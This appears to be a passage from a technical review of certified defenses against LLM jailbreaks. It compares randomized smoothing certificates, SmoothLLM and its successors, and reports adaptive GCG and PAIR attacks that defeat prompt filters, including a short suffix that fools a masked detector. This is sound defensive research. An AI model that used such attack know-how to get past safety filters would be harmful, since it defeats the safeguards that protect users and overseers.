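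With β = 0.1 and tokens randomly replaced instead of masked, the GPT-4o detector had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens, compared with 1.54 for Llama-3-8B and 1.02 for Vicuna-7B. Averages over the GPT-4o, Llama-2 and Vicuna detectors show that the radius depends heavily on the threshold.

| Share of copies that must look harmful | Average radius, masking | Average radius, random replacement |
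|---|---|---|
| 0.0046% | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| 0.1% | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 |

A low threshold makes the guarantee one-sided. The proof shows that a few copies of a harmful request will still look harmful after two changes, but it can't rule out a false alarm on a benign request. It allows for one changed token to raise the share of flagged copies from 0 to 90%. Applying the threshold also takes a lot of computation, since a prompt right at the threshold would need about 22,000 detector calls before one copy was flagged.

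In a second test, Chen and colleagues looked at changes near the end of a prompt, where attackers often add a suffix. They added 20 repetitions of a padding string to the end of the request and applied noise with β = 0.25 to everything after the first ten tokens. The Llama-3-8B detector had an average certified radius of 6.41 tokens with random replacement and 6.57 with masking. These figures are numbers of replaced tokens inside the noisy region, not the length of a suffix that an attacker may add.

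They also reflect the settings more than the detector. With masking, the bound can't exceed β^d, so certifying d changes requires β^d to be above the threshold. At β = 0.25, this holds for seven tokens but not for eight, so no detector could have scored above seven. At β = 0.1, the limit is four. Raising β to 0.5 increased the measured radius with masking to 12.35, and at β = 1 it became infinite, because the detector then ignored everything except the fixed beginning.

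A certified radius can be too large. Changing "hack into a corporate network" to "log into a corporate network" replaces one word and makes the request harmless, but a detector with a certified radius of one token around the first request has to flag the second as well. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand the largest number of token changes that the harmful meaning of each AdvBench request would always survive, and the average was 2.12. The GPT-4o detector's average radius of 2.02 is close to that. With masking, the Llama-3-8B detector's average radius rose from 1.82 to 2.76 when GPT-4o repaired the text instead of the usual repair model. This is probably because GPT-4o sometimes restored a harmful request from the context after the harmful words were gone.

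### Why the certificates cover detectors and not answers

In principle, the same proof could cover a chat model's answers. The defender would send noisy copies of the prompt to the model, have a judge grade each answer, and let p be the share graded safe. The proof would then guarantee that a minimum share of the answers stayed safe after the attack.

The low threshold makes that guarantee useless for a chat model. A detector can block a prompt because of one suspicious copy in 22,000, but for a chat model, a threshold this low would only guarantee that an answer is safe with a probability of at least 0.0046%. A useful guarantee would need a threshold close to 1, where the certified radius is zero at these noise levels. Chen and colleagues mention the narrower option of certifying that the model doesn't begin its answer with "sure", but this only covers attacks that aim for that word.

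A certified detector also leaves the chat model behind it unchanged, so the certificate does not cover how the model will respond to a harmful request that gets past the detector.

### What happens to defenses without a proof?

Chen and colleagues also attacked several defenses directly. Their attack builds on GCG and changes one token at a time in a 20-token suffix. Unlike most earlier tests, it optimizes the suffix against the whole defended system instead of the bare model, and it ensures that the model receives exactly the tokens that were optimized. On Llama-3-8B with a filter for unnatural text, a 100-step version succeeded 88% of the time. Its success rate was 8% without the first change and 9% without the second.

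The table shows how often Vicuna-7B refused under this attack.

| Defense | Suffix optimized without the defense | Suffix optimized through the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for unnatural text | 98% | 0% |
| Examples of refusals in the prompt | 96% | 0% |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 86% | 0% |
| Trained defensive prompt | 86% | 0% |
| Random masking and repair | 86% | 86% |
| Random replacement and repair | 92% | 82% |

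The four deterministic defenses also fell to between 0% and 2% on Llama-2 and Llama-3. The researchers counted refusals by keyword search, so some responses not counted as refusals may have been harmless. Even so, the first column alone would have been very misleading about how well these defenses hold up against an attacker who knows about them.

The two random defenses look much stronger, but Chen and colleagues don't believe those numbers, because noise makes the attack's search unreliable without removing the weak points. Their masked detector labels a request for bomb-making instructions as safe if the suffix is "do not answer this question", which is well within 20 tokens. The true robustness of these defenses is somewhere between the roughly two tokens covered by the proof and the level measured by the attack, which fails to find suffixes known to exist.

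### SmoothLLM and its successors

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply randomized smoothing to jailbreaks. The defense makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each, and sends every copy to the chat model. A judge decides whether each response is a jailbreak. The defense then takes a majority vote and returns one of the responses that agree with the majority.

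The original guarantee assumes that the adversarial suffix is what Robey and colleagues call k-unstable, meaning that it fails whenever at least k of its characters change and works otherwise. Given the prompt's length, the share of characters changed, and k, one can calculate the probability that a single copy defeats the attack, and from that the probability that a majority of copies do. They based this assumption on experiments in which changing 10% of a GCG suffix cut its success rate to below 1%.

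SmoothLLM's guarantee requires jailbreaks to be sensitive to changes in the prompt, whereas a margin certificate requires refusals to be insensitive to them. SmoothLLM works against jailbreaks that fail after small changes, such as the GCG prompts that Gradient Cuff detects. Its guarantee covers only suffixes with the assumed fragility, not every suffix of a given length, so an attacker who finds a jailbreak that survives those changes falls outside it.

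Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama-2 and Vicuna. Attack success didn't drop to zero at some k but decayed gradually. For GCG on Llama-2 with randomly placed changes, they fitted the curve

success rate ≈ 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

which never falls below 1.3%. They therefore replaced k-instability with a weaker condition, that a copy with at least k changed characters still jailbreaks the model with a probability of at most ε.

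In the worked example, an organization accepts an ε of 5%. The curve falls below 5% at k = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the defense changes 24 characters in each copy. At least six of these changes fall in the suffix about 98% of the time, so the probability that a single copy defeats the attack is at least 0.95 × 0.98, or 93%. A majority vote over ten copies raises that to more than 99.9%, above the organization's target of 95%.

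The vote helps this much only if every suffix has a 5% chance of surviving. The fitted curve is an average over many attack prompts, and an average of 5% could also mean that one suffix in 20 survives nearly every change. Voting wouldn't stop that suffix, so the defense would fail for 5% of attacks no matter how many copies it made. Measuring survival separately for each suffix would show which is true. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defense.

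Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, add a repair step. After the random changes, another operation such as spell-checking, paraphrasing or summarizing turns each copy back into ordinary text. Their theorem states that a majority of N copies will be refused with a probability of at least 1 − ε if the chance of refusal for a single copy is at least

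1/2 + √( ln(1/ε) / (2N) )

For an ε of 5%, the model has to refuse each altered copy with a probability of at least 89% if there are ten copies, or 62% if there are 100. The theorem therefore guarantees a very reliable refusal only if the model already refuses each copy fairly reliably, which the theorem doesn't prove. It also gives no certified radius. The paper's "Lipschitz constant" is a minimum rate at which refusals must rise as the defense changes more of the prompt, whereas the usual one is a maximum rate of change.

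The defense does well in tests, though not as well as the word "guaranteed" suggests. The table shows PAIR's success rate when it adapts to each defense. It also shows Vicuna's accuracy on a test of following harmless instructions, which was 38.1% without any defense. Erase-and-Check is an older method that deletes parts of the prompt and checks what is left.

| Defense | Vicuna | Llama-2 | Qwen2.5 | GPT-3.5 | Vicuna's accuracy on harmless instructions |
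|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | 60% | 8% | 28% | 40% | 19.8% |
| Erase-and-Check | 12% | 2% | 6% | 10% | 19.3% |
| Disrupt and rectify | 22% | 2% | 12% | 16% | 36.7% |

The repair step preserves most of the model's usefulness, whereas SmoothLLM roughly halves it. But more than a fifth of adapted attacks still succeeded against Vicuna.

### How do certified radii compare with real rewrites?

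A certified radius of two tokens covers very few of the changes that users and attackers make. Chen's certificates count replaced tokens at fixed positions and don't allow for insertions or deletions. Putting "please" in front of a request moves every later token by one position, so nearly the whole request would count as changed.

| Change to a harmful request | Approximate size | Within a radius of two tokens? |
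|---|---|---|
| Swap one word for a synonym of the same token length | 1 or 2 tokens | yes |
| Add a word at the start | nearly every position | no |
| Add a GCG suffix | 20 tokens | no |
| Paraphrase the sentence | most tokens | no |
| Wrap the request in a role-play | dozens or hundreds of tokens | no |

The certificates therefore can't rule out the flips that paraphrasing causes. Working with characters doesn't help, because when Chen and colleagues applied their proof to SmoothLLM's random character changes, the GPT-4o detector had an average radius of 3.84 characters, shorter than most words.

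Counting tokens is also a poor way to measure how much a request has changed. A paraphrase can replace every token without changing the meaning, while replacing the single token "hack" with "log" reverses it. A certificate based on meaning would be more useful, but it would need a measure of distance between meanings that an attacker can't manipulate, and no one has one yet.

### What could class-specific sensitivity add?

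The smoothing certificates are weak because they use only one number about the detector, the share of noisy copies of the original prompt that it flags, and have to hold for the worst detector with that share. Chen and colleagues show that no proof can do better with that number alone. Tighter certificates need more information about the detector, and Chen and colleagues suggest Lipschitz-type limits as one possibility.

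Even a modest limit on sensitivity would help. Suppose we could prove that changing one visible token never lowers the detector's score by more than 0.2. With β = 0.1 and p = 0.99, each replaced token is visible 90% of the time, so it lowers the smoothed score by at most 0.18. After two changes, the smoothed score is at least 0.63. With an ordinary threshold of one half, the certified radius would be two tokens, whereas the existing proof gives zero.

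No single limit of this kind suits every class of prompt. The score should change sharply between "hack into" and "log into", but hardly at all between two wordings of a plainly harmful request. Jain's synthetic model gives some reason to think that safety training can make the score nearly constant across such rewordings. A limit only around plainly harmful requests could be much tighter than one for all prompts, and it wouldn't force the model to be insensitive elsewhere. It would also make sense to limit only the refusal score, since the content of an answer has to change when a benign question does.

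Measured sensitivity can't supply the limit, for the same reason that a gradient can't supply L. The average for harmful prompts doesn't bound how steep the refusal score can get near any one of them, and the limit would have to hold for the masked and garbled copies as well as for readable text. The measurements could still show where a proof is worth attempting. If the refusal score were steep around many harmful requests, no valid limit could be tight there, and researchers would know to retrain the detector first.

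Sensitivity measurements could also help to choose the noise. Masking every token at the same rate hides the few words that make a request harmful as often as any others. A defender who knew from the measurements which tokens the detector relies on could mask those less often. The proof would then have to account for an attacker who changes the prompt to change the masking rates, which Chen and colleagues describe as an open problem.

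Their other proposal is to measure the detector's smoothed score at several related prompts instead of one, and require the worst-case detector to match all the measurements. This needs no limit on slopes. Paraphrases of the same harmful request would be natural choices for the prompts. Each additional measurement rules out some of the strange detectors that make the present bound so low. However, the simple calculation behind the current certificates may no longer work, and no one has shown how much the radius would grow.
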